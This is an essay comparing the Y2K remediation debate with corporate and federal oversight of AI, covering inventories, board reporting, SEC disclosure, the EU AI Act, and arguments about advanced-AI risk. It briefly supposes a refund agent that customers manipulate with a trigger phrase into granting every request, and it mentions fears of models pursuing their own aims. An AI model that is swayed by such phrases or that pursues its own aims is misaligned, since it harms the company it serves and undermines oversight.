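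The doubters had recommended dealing with failures as they came, and manual operation comes close to that. Clock rollbacks do too, and the committee believed they were the most common repair outside the United States, though it gave no count. A rollback only postpones the fault, but it got those systems into 2000 for very little money.

Many countries also switched equipment off. Airports in several countries cancelled flights, according to Deseret News' *What Y2K bug?*, and Air Vietnam had planned not to fly on 31 December or 1 January. Brown and Campbell's description of embedded chips helps to explain why this worked. Many devices use a clock only to measure how long something takes, by subtracting a start time from an end time. A pump running at midnight might subtract a time in 99 from a time in 00 and get an absurd answer. If someone switched the pump off overnight and restarted it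 on 1 January, both times would be in 00 and the answer would be right without any repair.

Countries that did nothing could also benefit from other people's repairs. Rankin pointed out that American companies designed most of the world's hardware and software, so a fault fixed in the United States was often fixed everywhere. Umpleby gives a better reason to believe this. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in electricity networks, water supplies and pipelines, and engineers who found the vulnerable equipment published what they knew. But somebody still had to install each repair, and customers didn't always do so, as when shops ignored CyberCash's free upgrade.

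### Small firms and schools

Small firms are a better test than countries of whether the effort was necessary. The United States had more than 23 million of them, and early in 1999 a large share planned to do nothing. In November, Brown and Campbell still counted small businesses, schools and health care among the least prepared. They expected failures there to be easy to fix and to have little effect beyond the organisation itself.

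The countries and firms that did little seem to have been right. The Australian economist John Quiggin makes the fullest case against the effort in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He observes that small firms and schools that had made no repairs had few problems, if any, when they reopened in January. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion accepted that there had been relatively few reports of trouble. It explained that firms of every size tend not to report problems they can fix quickly, and that most companies surveyed before the rollover had already had failures that the public never noticed. Quiggin replied that this showed that "fix on failure", or repairing faults as they appear, was working. He argued that if small firms were repairing faults before any customer noticed, they had not needed to spend money in advance.

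His reply is convincing for small firms, but it doesn't show that large ones could have done the same. A typical shop ran a few off-the-shelf programs on a personal computer. If its accounting software failed, the owner could write invoices by hand until the supplier sent a new version. Union Pacific had about 7,000 of its own programs, so no supplier could have sent it replacements.

The CyberCash shops that had not upgraded are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because other merchants had upgraded the same program. The old version billed customers twice, but most of these shops upgraded within three weeks. The fault was real, but fixing it late cost the shops little. Their customers and the card companies bore part of the cost.

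*Reflection on Y2K*, Young's survey of people who had worked on Y2K projects, found that even companies that started late usually finished before the deadline. This is further evidence that starting late was not the same as doing nothing.

### Quiggin's argument

Before the rollover, Quiggin wrote newspaper articles predicting that little would happen. His 2005 paper accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. The argument has four premises.

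Software always has faults, and people cope with them, as offices do when the computer is down. Where a failure would be intolerable, well-designed equipment has an independent backup or fails safely, as level-crossing gates do by dropping when the power goes out. But the worry about Y2K was that many systems would fail together, including backups of the same design as the equipment they protected.

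Competent designers do not let anything vital depend on a date, because date calculations are prone to error. Every leap year must have produced some mistakes that nobody thought worth reporting. A chip whose battery had run down would also lose the date, so a machine that needed the right date would already have stopped. But the leap-year comparison is weak, because a missed leap day makes a date wrong by only one day, while a misread century makes it wrong by a hundred years. The battery argument doesn't cover Brown and Campbell's pumps either. A pump can work for years with the wrong date, as long as its clock runs steadily, and still go wrong when the year changes from 99 to 00. Restarting the pump would usually have fixed it, though, which supports Quiggin's case.

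**Hardly anything failed in 1999, when some accounting systems already had to handle 2000 dates.** Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, so their systems had to process the new dates months early. Archives of IT, a British history project, records a warning that companies with financial years starting on 1 April 1999 might have trouble. Quiggin also discussed these early financial years in a blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (2009), writing that many of these organisations had not finished their repairs and none had serious problems.

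He also used the forecasters' own numbers to argue against them. According to Quiggin (2004), an earlier version of the paper, Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent during the rest of that year. On those figures, 2000 would bring nearly twice as many failures as 1999. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, he concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero such failures, even if everybody stopped repairing their systems.

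Of the four premises, this had the most evidence behind it before the rollover. But it partly repeats the prevention paradox, because organisations whose financial year began in April 1999 knew their deadline was early and had good reason to repair their accounting software first. Quiggin says that some were poorly prepared but does not name them. The start of those financial years tested accounting systems, not telephone exchanges or power stations. Seeing no critical failures in 1999 also doesn't prove that the risk was low. If the risk had been high enough to cause an average of three that year, there would still have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, and five or six would have been expected in 2000.

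**Countries and firms that did little came to no harm.** Quiggin rejected the explanation that these countries relied less on computers. That might be true of very poor countries, he wrote, but it was absurd to say it of Italy, and the less advanced countries should have suffered more because they ran older machines. He was also unimpressed by the explanation that latecomers had borrowed the early starters' work. Borrowing would not have helped much if the danger lay in millions of separate devices that somebody had to check one by one, and if it did help, Australia should have waited and borrowed too.

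Borrowing could help a great deal even with millions of devices, because engineers with a published list of the vulnerable models can ignore the rest. His suggestion that Australia should have waited is harder to answer. A country that waits gets cheaper tools and better information, as long as some other country goes first. In 1997 nobody could be sure the information would arrive in time, and a country more dependent on computers had more to lose by waiting.

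Quiggin concluded from these premises that governments and companies should have repaired the few critical systems that had to run continuously, such as aircraft navigation, and fixed the rest only if they failed. He thought the evidence for this was sufficient in early 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year.

Even if he was right, most of the money had gone by then. IDC's yearly estimates for the United States, in billions of dollars, were:

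| 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 15.5 | 27.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

By the end of 1998, Americans had spent about $79 billion of the $114 billion, or 70 per cent. If spending ran evenly through 1999, the share had reached 82 per cent by midyear. Stopping all repairs in July 1999 would have saved at most $20 billion, and Quiggin wanted repairs to critical systems to continue. To show that most of the American money was wasted, he needs evidence that people had in 1996 or 1997, and the quiet financial years came too late to provide it.

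### Why nobody recommended waiting

Quiggin's explanation of the overspending has held up better than his estimate of it. A manager who recommended fix on failure would get little credit if she was right, because the company would merely have saved some money, but she would be blamed if a system broke. A manager who recommended repairing everything took no such risk, since a quiet New Year would look like proof that she had succeeded. Society would have gained from more scepticism, but any sceptic who was wrong would have faced the consequences alone.

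He thought lawsuits made this worse, because American juries are hard on companies that knowingly ignore a small risk. He considered a successful suit "virtually guaranteed" against any organisation that skipped the repairs and then had a system failure. Claimants mostly lost the American cases up to the rollover, but managers in 1998 were relying on lawyers' warnings and did not yet have those results.

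He also claimed that only English-speaking countries took Y2K seriously, and attributed this to fear of lawsuits and to newspapers copying each other's stories. But other countries took it seriously too. Sweden ranked first in the spending index. The Senate committee cited analysts who believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States. Japan planned to have 100,000 technicians on call on New Year's Eve.

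Quiggin proposed countering the pressure to conform by giving somebody the official job of arguing against the consensus. His model was the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who until 1983 collected evidence against proposed saints. He also wanted governments to evaluate such programmes properly afterwards. Australia had spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but its official final report was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. He admitted that neither reform was likely to have prevented the overspending, though both might have reduced it.

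### The argument twenty-five years later

Quiggin returned to the subject at the twenty-fifth anniversary in a blog post, *Y2K*. He thought that hardly anyone had changed their mind and that people's views depended on where they had worked. Programmers in large organisations remembered a huge effort that fixed plenty of faults, while owners of small businesses remembered a worry they could do little about. Quiggin had sat on the board of a government body that mostly published reports and had no systems that depended on dates, yet it had received advice to check everything, down to the microwave ovens.

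Several readers who had done Y2K work replied beneath the post. One had written software for medical laboratories and had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland. Because blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent, the laboratory could not simply have worked through the backlog later. Another, who had worked in systems support, said staff could check a hundred systems and find nothing, and the next might contain a serious fault. This reader suspected that without the work Australia's welfare payments would have failed, perhaps for hours or days.

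Quiggin answered that this confirmed his point. He agreed that the repairs had succeeded in large organisations with critical systems that needed correct dates, but objected that the same approach had wasted other people's time and money. The support worker then conceded that there had been "overkill", but blamed administrators for it, not programmers. These are recollections from a handful of people who chose to comment, but in this exchange the two sides disagreed about little once they discussed particular systems.

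### Three separate questions

Much of the public argument comes from treating three questions as one: whether the fault was real, whether it was worth fixing, and whether it was worth fixing everywhere.

The fault was real. Engineers could test for it by setting a clock forward, so the evidence does not depend on the quiet New Year. Brown and Campbell reported that tests at some electric power plants showed unrepaired date errors could force a plant to shut down. Thomas's own cases, such as Heathrow's lifts, are good evidence against the widespread belief, described in a summary of his lecture, that greedy consultants invented the bug, though some suppliers did exaggerate the problem to sell upgrades.

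Every official verdict was that the repairs had been worthwhile. The Senate committee judged the spending necessary because the consequences of doing nothing were "too dire to justify a lesser effort". Koskinen said that without the work of the previous two years "the world as we knew it would end". In its April 2000 review, *Modernising Government in Action*, the UK Government thanked the thousands of people who had done the work and asked how ministers could build on it. In January 2001 a British minister told Parliament that the work had cost central government £380 million and had left the country "almost untouched by the bug" (Hansard, 2001), although the bug had caused some women in Sheffield to receive wrong test results.

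These officials were all judging programmes they had run or promoted. The historian Zachary Loeb, who had no such stake, has also argued that Y2K became a joke because the work succeeded.

None of them calculated how large a loss the repairs had to prevent to pay for themselves. If Americans spent $100 billion, the repairs would break even by removing a one-in-five chance of losing $500 billion, about a twentieth of the country's annual output. Rankin, who called the repairs insurance, put the chance of a major failure at no more than one in 20 by December 1999. At those odds, the loss would have to be $2 trillion for the repairs to break even. But his figure was for the risk that remained after the repairs, and the decision to make them depended on the risk in 1996 or 1997, which was much more uncertain.

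Forecasts of the damage don't show whether the effort was necessary either. Nick Gogerty, an analyst in London, predicted $1.1 trillion of damage worldwide and about $115 billion in the United States, according to Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages cost US$1.1 trillion*. He was forecasting the damage that would occur despite the repairs, and he was badly wrong.

The decision was easier for a single large company. Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost less than 1 per cent of a year's operating revenue, and a company that could not send bills or take orders for a month would lose far more than that. When someone asked Joe Weiss of the Electric Power Research Institute why he hadn't told the public that the grid would work, he answered, "We did not know that it would work." Quiggin agrees that repairing critical systems was sensible given what people knew.

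His case is strongest against repairing everything. Suppose an organisation has 100 minor systems. Checking and repairing each one in advance costs $5,000, or $500,000 in all. If it does nothing, ten of them will fail, and each failure will cost $15,000 in emergency repairs and lost work. Waiting therefore costs $150,000, which is $350,000 less, because the organisation doesn't have to check the 90 systems that would not have failed.

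If every other organisation makes the same calculation, they all need programmers at once in January, repairs take weeks, and each failure costs $60,000. Waiting then costs $600,000, which is more than repairing in advance. Brown and Campbell gave this as a reason for governments to take an interest, because many small failures together could overwhelm the people able to fix them. Fix on failure probably worked so well for small firms partly because large firms had not tried it.

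Waiting also works only if somebody notices the failure. Staff notice at once when a till stops working, but the Sheffield laboratory's program issued wrong results for months before anyone realised. Umpleby reports that Y2K managers considered 80 per cent of failures insignificant, while 16 per cent interrupted a service briefly and 4 per cent seriously. Those figures cover only the failures people had noticed, in organisations that had already repaired their most important systems, so they are weak evidence that waiting was safe.

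An organisation could therefore have left a system unrepaired if its failure would be obvious, harmless to others and quick to fix. Many non-critical systems met that description, yet US federal agencies repaired nearly all of theirs. Brown and Campbell had predicted this from the incentives. A firm with many competitors would accept some risk because it could not pass the cost of extra repairs on to its customers. Government agencies and regulated monopolies could, and their managers would suffer if anything broke, so they had "large incentives to fix everything".

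## How company boards oversee AI in 2025 and 2026

By late 1999, US federal agencies had listed the computer systems they depended on, after three years of arguing about what to include. They and many companies are near the start of the same work for AI, which here mostly means software that learned its behaviour from data, such as the language models behind chatbots.

AI can enter a company without any senior person deciding to adopt it. A retailer's payroll supplier might use a routine update to add a feature that summarises staff complaints. A recruiter might paste job applications into a chatbot through a personal account. Programmers might give an agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own steps, access to the stock system to reorder goods. AI is therefore a diffuse technology risk, as Y2K was. But AI is harder to list than two-digit years, which stayed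 where programmers had put them, because a supplier can add it to a program overnight.

### What a federal AI inventory records

Federal law requires US agencies to publish lists of their AI, and these lists are the best public evidence of how large organisations keep track of it. OMB, which collected the Y2K figures, also collects these inventories. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set deadlines of 22 December 2025 for submitting them and 28 January 2026 for publishing them, though agencies could withhold some entries. The Defense Department and the intelligence services were exempt. Agencies had to list AI embedded in other software, AI supplied by contractors, and any use they were unsure about.

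Each entry covers a use of AI, such as sorting benefit claims, rather than a program. It lists the problem the agency wants to solve, the AI's outputs, the supplier, the data behind the system and whether that data identifies people. It also lists the use's stage: pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. An agency must keep a retired use on the list for one more year, which makes it harder to quietly drop an awkward entry.

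Agencies answer more questions about deployed AI uses that they class as "high-impact", broadly those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. They report whether they tested the AI before deployment, whether someone independent reviewed it, and whether it has monitoring, a fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard, but must justify the waiver in writing and publish a summary. Crotty gave Y2K boards similar advice about the systems they left unrepaired.

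OMB also listed twenty everyday uses of AI that an agency can report once for the whole organisation, unless a particular use is high-impact. This is sensible for transcribing meetings or sorting email, but the list also includes generating code and managing security controls, where mistakes could spread into systems the agency considers vital.

### How complete the lists are

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a federal total of 3,611, up 105 per cent from 1,757 a year earlier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69 per cent. The two figures use different totals for 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026) gives about 2,133 uses for that year, probably because agencies had added entries after the first count. NASA accounts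 for much of the growth. According to FedScoop, it reported 425 uses, an increase of about 2,260 per cent, which implies about 18 the year before. Without NASA, the 69 per cent growth falls to about 51 per cent.

Some agencies' AI inventories have been late or incomplete. GAO found in an earlier review that 15 agencies needed to correct or complete theirs. In March 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the IRS's inventory left out some of its uses of AI. Two months later GAO criticised the Small Business Administration, which had published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. The agency's first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026).

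The gaps are worst for high-impact uses of AI. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed ones lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Some of the blanks may be excusable, because agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place. But most of the questions were multiple choice, and an agency that had not yet tested a system could have reported that.

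Agencies are also reclassifying systems again. In 2024 they had to flag any AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome affecting people's rights or safety. The 2025 definition covers only AI that is a principal basis for the outcome. Brookings compared the two years' lists and found that agencies still flagged 175 of the uses they had flagged in 2024 and had removed the flag from 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

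That reasoning is weak for one of them, a tool that helps FBI field offices triage threats. An agent reads the report and makes the decision, but if the tool ranks a serious threat near the bottom, the agent may not read that report in time. The Sheffield laboratory's program caused harm in the same way.

Private companies rarely publish their lists of AI systems, so outsiders cannot count the systems on them. The US standards agency NIST recommends an inventory in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023). *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) summarises a survey of 130 executives who work on governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship. Many of their companies had written AI principles and added AI to their existing risk structures, but practice was uneven.

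A company that builds its list by asking each department will miss the recruiter's personal account, because an employee who is breaking a rule has little reason to mention it. The company may list the stock agent but not what the agent can do. OMB's form also has no specific field for an agent's permissions, such as which records it can delete or how much money it can spend. An agent that can read stock levels could have almost the same entry as one that can place orders.

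### What directors hear

Only 39 per cent of the boards of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, had any form of AI oversight, even counting a single director with AI expertise as oversight. The figure comes from research by the consulting firm McKinsey, cited in an Axios article that Currier (2026) reposted in *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk*.

Boards that have an arrangement for overseeing AI often give the work to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts and often risk controls. Cohn (2026), in *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI*, reports a survey by the accounting firm Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality that found these committees were doing more on AI but their members' readiness was still developing. The Conference Board (2026), a business research organisation, said many companies were still working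 out who is responsible for oversight and how staff should report problems upwards.

Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) gives the best figure for how often boards discuss AI, from a survey of 772 directors and senior executives worldwide. The figure may sound worse than it is, because a board that meets eight times a year and discusses AI at four of those meetings falls outside the 26 per cent but still matches the quarterly minimum that US regulators set for bank boards in 1997. Protiviti also found that companies whose boards discussed AI regularly reported higher returns on it. Protiviti sells advice on such matters, so it has an interest in this finding. The cause may also run the other way, since directors will naturally talk more about a project that is making money.

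Many directors doubt that their boards are equipped to oversee AI. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 71 per cent said their boards needed stronger AI skills. Among executives who responded to the Conference Board, 23 per cent called their board highly fluent in AI and 25 per cent said it had little fluency or none.

The usual remedy is to recruit directors who know the technology, but boards are doing little of this. Among directors of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, the share with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5 per cent in 2021 to 2.7 per cent in 2025. PwC found that 81 per cent of directors considered a candidate's fit with the board's culture very important, while 27 per cent thought the same of specialist expertise.

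Expertise may matter less than these surveys imply, since bank directors who had never written a program could follow a good Y2K report. The bigger weakness may be the information in AI reports. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) highlights a PwC survey finding that boards do not think highly of the information behind their companies' AI strategy.

Directors' worries about AI give some idea of the measures they use. When directors chose up to three AI risks that concerned them most, 69 per cent chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property, 44 per cent chose heavy investment without clear returns, and 35 per cent chose overreliance on AI that weakens human judgement. Companies already report on security and money, but few have an established way to report on weakening judgement.

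### Compared with the bank report of 1997

The table compares what bank directors received under the 1997 rules with OMB's inventory, which probably requires more information than most companies' own lists do. The inventory's questions about testing and fail-safes apply only to deployed high-impact uses.

| What bank directors received | Nearest answer in an OMB entry | What a director would still lack |
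|---|---|---|
| Critical systems in each phase | Stage of each use | How many uses have changed since their last test |
| Results of tests | Whether the agency tested before deployment | The result, the date and the version it tested |
| Progress at key suppliers | The supplier's name | Whether the supplier has since changed the model |
| Progress against the plan | None, since the only date is when the use began | The date of the next test or review |
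| Contingency plans and trigger dates | Whether there is a fail-safe | What would make someone use it, and who decides |

Trigger dates can apply to some AI risks, even though AI has no equivalent of 1 January 2000. Suppliers of language models regularly announce when they will switch off older versions, and a company whose software depends on one of these must move to a newer model and test again. If that takes three months and the old model ends on 30 June, the trigger date is 31 March. For other failures the trigger has to be an event, such as an error rate above 2 per cent for a week.

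A board could receive all this in a few lines. A hypothetical retailer might report 34 AI uses: 9 pilots, 21 deployed and 4 retired. Six are high-impact, and the company has tested the current version of four of them. One of the other two, an agent that grants refunds, changed models in May. A director who reads this knows what to ask about, which she wouldn't if managers said only that the company had adopted AI principles.

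### What companies tell investors

The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as a risk has risen quickly. The Conference Board found that 12 per cent did so in 2023, and Fortune (2025) gives the Conference Board's figure for 2024 as 58 per cent. The Conference Board (2025) counted 72 per cent in annual reports available by mid-August 2025, and by December its figure was 83 per cent. That last rise is about 55 companies, but most large companies file their annual reports early in the year, so a change in how the researchers counted may explain part of it. The Conference Board's definition of AI also includes robotics and automation.

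Smaller companies mention AI less than larger ones. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the SEC and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2024. Most of the risks were legal or competitive, including falling behind rivals. Many of the descriptions were generic, though the study did not measure how many.

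*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) sorted statements about AI risk in 9,821 UK annual reports by how informative they were. It classed a statement as boilerplate if it would fit any company that used AI, such as "AI poses risks to our business that we continue to monitor." A moderate statement named a particular risk but no concrete response, and a substantive one gave more detail. Of the 2025 reports, 41.2 per cent mentioned AI risk, but only 4.3 per cent did so substantively.

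Y2K disclosures had the same weakness in early 1998, and the SEC responded with its formal release that July. The SEC's current leaders do not want to issue a similar release on AI.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency, voted on AI disclosure on 4 December 2025. According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), it recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how the board oversees it, if at all, report separately how they use it, and report any material effects on their own operations and on customers. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) records 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions.

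Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, had already rejected the idea at the same meeting. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports his view that the rules already require companies to disclose material AI matters. Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that companies use AI in different ways, so investors should expect their disclosures to differ. In March, Atkins repeated that "checklists" were no substitute for judging what matters to a reasonable investor (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, 2026).

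The two sides are closer than this suggests. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) quotes the committee's draft, which proposed adding AI guidance to existing disclosure items, including MD&A, because those items were already flexible enough. The SEC's Y2K release also gave detailed guidance without adding a new rule.

In 2023 the SEC began requiring companies to report material cyber incidents within four business days and to describe how they manage cyber risk. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, cite that rule in proposing that companies add AI risks to their existing filings. Even a specific rule may not prevent vague disclosures, though. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* favours more specific guidance but notes that research on cyber disclosures has consistently found boilerplate.

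The D&O Diary pointed out that the committee's proposal covered the effects of a company's AI but not the risks, and ignored AI used by competitors, customers or suppliers. As an example, it cited a lawsuit in which Reddit shareholders allege that the company played down the harm from Google's use of AI. A complete inventory of a company's own AI could miss that kind of risk.

### False claims about AI

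The SEC has been more willing to act against companies that exaggerate their claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges of making false claims about using AI. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders, had misled investors by saying the system removed the need for human order-takers, when people were helping with the great majority of orders. Atkins confirmed in March 2026 that the agency had brought cases over exaggerated AI claims, and Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief is also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

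Investigators can more easily prove that a company exaggerated its use of AI than that it wrongly left out a risk. They can find out whether people or software took the orders, but they would struggle to show that a company should have known how often its chatbot would be wrong. Exaggerating therefore carries more legal risk than being vague, which probably helps explain why so many company statements about AI could have come from any company.

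### Applying the gross test to a refund agent

Under the gross test of 1998, a company had to judge its Y2K risk as if its repairs would not work. Suppose the imaginary retailer earns $60 million a year and regards anything above $3 million as material. Its refund agent handles 10,000 requests a week, worth $120 each on average, and company policy is to refuse 40 per cent of them. The controls on the agent are spot checks by staff and alerts for unusual patterns. With these working, the agent wrongly grants 100 refunds a week. Without them, the worst case is that it grants every request, perhaps because customers have discovered a phrase that triggers approval, which would mean 4,000 wrong refunds a week.

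| | Controls work | Controls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per week | $12,000 | $480,000 |
| Cost if someone notices after 4 weeks | $48,000 | $1.92 million |
| Cost if someone notices after 13 weeks | $156,000 | $6.24 million |

On a net basis, the loss is about $624,000 over a whole year, and the company does not have to disclose it. On a gross basis, the loss becomes material after a little more than six weeks, so disclosure depends on how quickly someone notices. If the alerts have also failed, the company may not notice until the quarterly accounts, and it should disclose the loss.

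This is useful because it makes managers ask how they would find out. But the example covers only one kind of failure. The agent might instead refuse every request or give one customer another's address, and each failure would cost a different amount. With Y2K, companies at least knew what sort of error to expect.

The bigger difficulty is knowing when to stop testing. In 1998 a company that had substantially completed its tests and its checks on suppliers no longer had to assume failure, but there is no agreed standard for when an AI system is ready. Suppose staff test 300 refund requests and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none (0.99 to the power of 300). So they can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent, or 100 wrong refunds a week. This holds only for requests like those they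 tested, and only until the supplier changes the model.

If the test never ended, every company with an important use of AI would have to disclose it in every report, and investors would soon stop reading about it. To avoid some of this, a company could treat a use as tested for a named version and a fixed period, such as six months, and go back to assuming failure when the version changed or the period ended.

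### The law on companies that use AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that use AI, which it calls deployers, as well as on those that develop it. The main duties apply to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers before using such a system on them. Lenders must assess how a credit-scoring system could affect people's rights before they start using it. Companies that breach these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

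The Act does not require a private company to list all its AI or report on it to the board, but a company cannot know whether it has high-risk uses until it has made such a list. In the Conference Board's survey, 9 per cent of executives said their companies were very prepared for AI regulation, and 28 per cent said they were at an early stage.

The EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its duties on high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 the European Parliament and member governments both backed December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. No legislature could move the Y2K deadline, so boards in 1999 could plan backward from a fixed date. Boards that prepared early for August 2026 paid for the work sooner than their competitors, which may discourage managers from preparing early for the next deadline.

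US bank supervisors asked for something close to a full board report in 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on models, meaning methods that turn data into numerical estimates, such as a credit score. The agencies told banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, with the dates of completed and planned checks and the period for which the bank expected each model to remain valid. Managers were to report significant model risks to the board regularly. The guidance covers several items that OMB's form lacks, including the time limit that the refund example needed.

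The 2011 guidance suits credit-scoring models but is a poor fit for a chatbot that drafts letters, because the chatbot produces no numerical estimate. US regulators filled part of this gap in 2023 with guidance on suppliers, under which a bank remains as responsible for a service it buys as for one it runs itself.

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI. Under the duty Allen described in *Caremark*, shareholders who sued over the retailer's refunds would probably lose, because the company misjudged a business risk but broke no law. Shareholders would have a better case if a hiring tool had discriminated illegally and the board did nothing after managers warned it. The EU's rules could therefore make oversight claims in Delaware somewhat stronger by making carelessness about some uses of AI illegal.

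### Whether AI needs its own regime

Peirce warned that requiring companies to disclose board oversight of AI could push them into creating "a superfluous AI oversight function". The worry is reasonable because companies already have people responsible for security, privacy, suppliers and legal compliance, whose jobs cover the AI risks that directors and executives name most often. The Conference Board found that 58 per cent of executives counted cybersecurity among their most significant AI risks and 33 per cent counted privacy.

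Existing law also applies to AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A separate AI committee might weaken control. If a purchased program leaks customer data, the security team and the AI committee may each have assumed that the other had checked it.

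But each of these functions covers only part of the company's AI. The purchasing department approved the payroll software before it contained any AI, and may never look at it again. The security team can confirm that the refund agent has not been hacked without noticing that it grants refunds to anyone who phrases the request in a certain way. The Federal Aviation Administration's Y2K work had the same weakness until a central office took over.

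The duplication argument is therefore strong against new committees, AI principles and specialist directors, but weak against a single list with test results. A company can give the list to its audit committee and leave security and privacy where they are. Somebody would have to keep the list up to date indefinitely, whereas a Y2K inventory was no longer needed by the spring of 2000. OMB's approach of reporting everyday uses in bulk would reduce that work, provided that the company removed writing code and managing security controls from the everyday uses.

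## Whether the comparison with Y2K holds for advanced AI

Lists and board reports can help a retailer that buys AI. The few companies that develop the most advanced models face a different problem, because people warn of much worse harms from those models than wrong refunds. Criminals might use AI to break into computers everywhere, or the models might pursue aims of their own. In 2026, people who dismissed these warnings and people who took them seriously both cited Y2K in support.

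### The "new Y2K" argument

The comparison started with hype rather than fear. Palo Alto Daily Post's *Hype about AI is overblown* (2023) likened the excitement over ChatGPT to "the hysteria over the Y2K bug". By 2026 commentators were using the comparison against predictions of disaster. On the conservative site Hot Air, Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package*, suggested that someone had planned the latest panic, while admitting to having no direct proof. Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, took up the phrase in November. The fullest version came from the political left, in Willies (2026), *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*. Its premises are roughly these:

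- Y2K was a real programming defect, but businesses inflated the fear of it because they could profit.
- AI is also a real technology, and executives exaggerate its power to justify investment, layoffs and deregulation.
- AI has no intelligence or intent of its own, because people design the models, choose the data and decide how to use them.

Pitcher (2026) argued in *AI alarmism is all too human* that people in the industry bring up the end of the world whenever AI drops out of the news, because attention brings investment. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* describes alarm about AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including a 1964 forecast of an age of famine.

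A commercial motive justifies checking a warning, but it isn't enough to reject one. Some Y2K suppliers exaggerated the risk to sell upgrades, but the date fault was real. Not all warnings about AI come from people selling it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, began to warn of an "existential threat" in 2023, soon after leaving Google. Willies also cites Federal Reserve research finding that Y2K spending probably did not cause the wider technology boom and bust, which is somewhat at odds with descriptions of a spending frenzy.

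The premise about intent is also weak, because a program can do harm without intending anything, as the Sheffield laboratory's program did. The track record is weak evidence because it includes only false alarms. Even the famine forecast is a doubtful example of a false alarm, since farmers in Asia soon began planting much more productive wheat and rice.

The sceptics accept more of AI's risks than their headlines suggest, and mainly reject the idea that AI itself could become the threat. Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped Doesn't Mean That It Can't Be Dangerous*, accepts that cyberattacks, economic damage and control of information are real dangers. Willies wants governments to regulate deceptive claims and protect workers.

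### Y2K as a warning that people heeded

The opposite argument appears on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* draws on Thomas's lecture and treats Y2K as practice for the international cooperation that advanced AI may require. Its premises are that the danger was real, that people acted on the warnings in time, and that their work prevented the disaster.

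Good evidence supports the first premise. Thomas describes how, in mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting nothing to happen, and the computers shut the reactor down. The third premise is weaker, because some late starters did well. According to the post, Y2K was also easier to deal with than COVID-19 because repaired systems stayed repaired, the work had a definite end, and owners could test their systems by changing the date. One reader added that companies had about three years to budget for a one-off job. These are also reasons to doubt that Y2K is a good model for AI.

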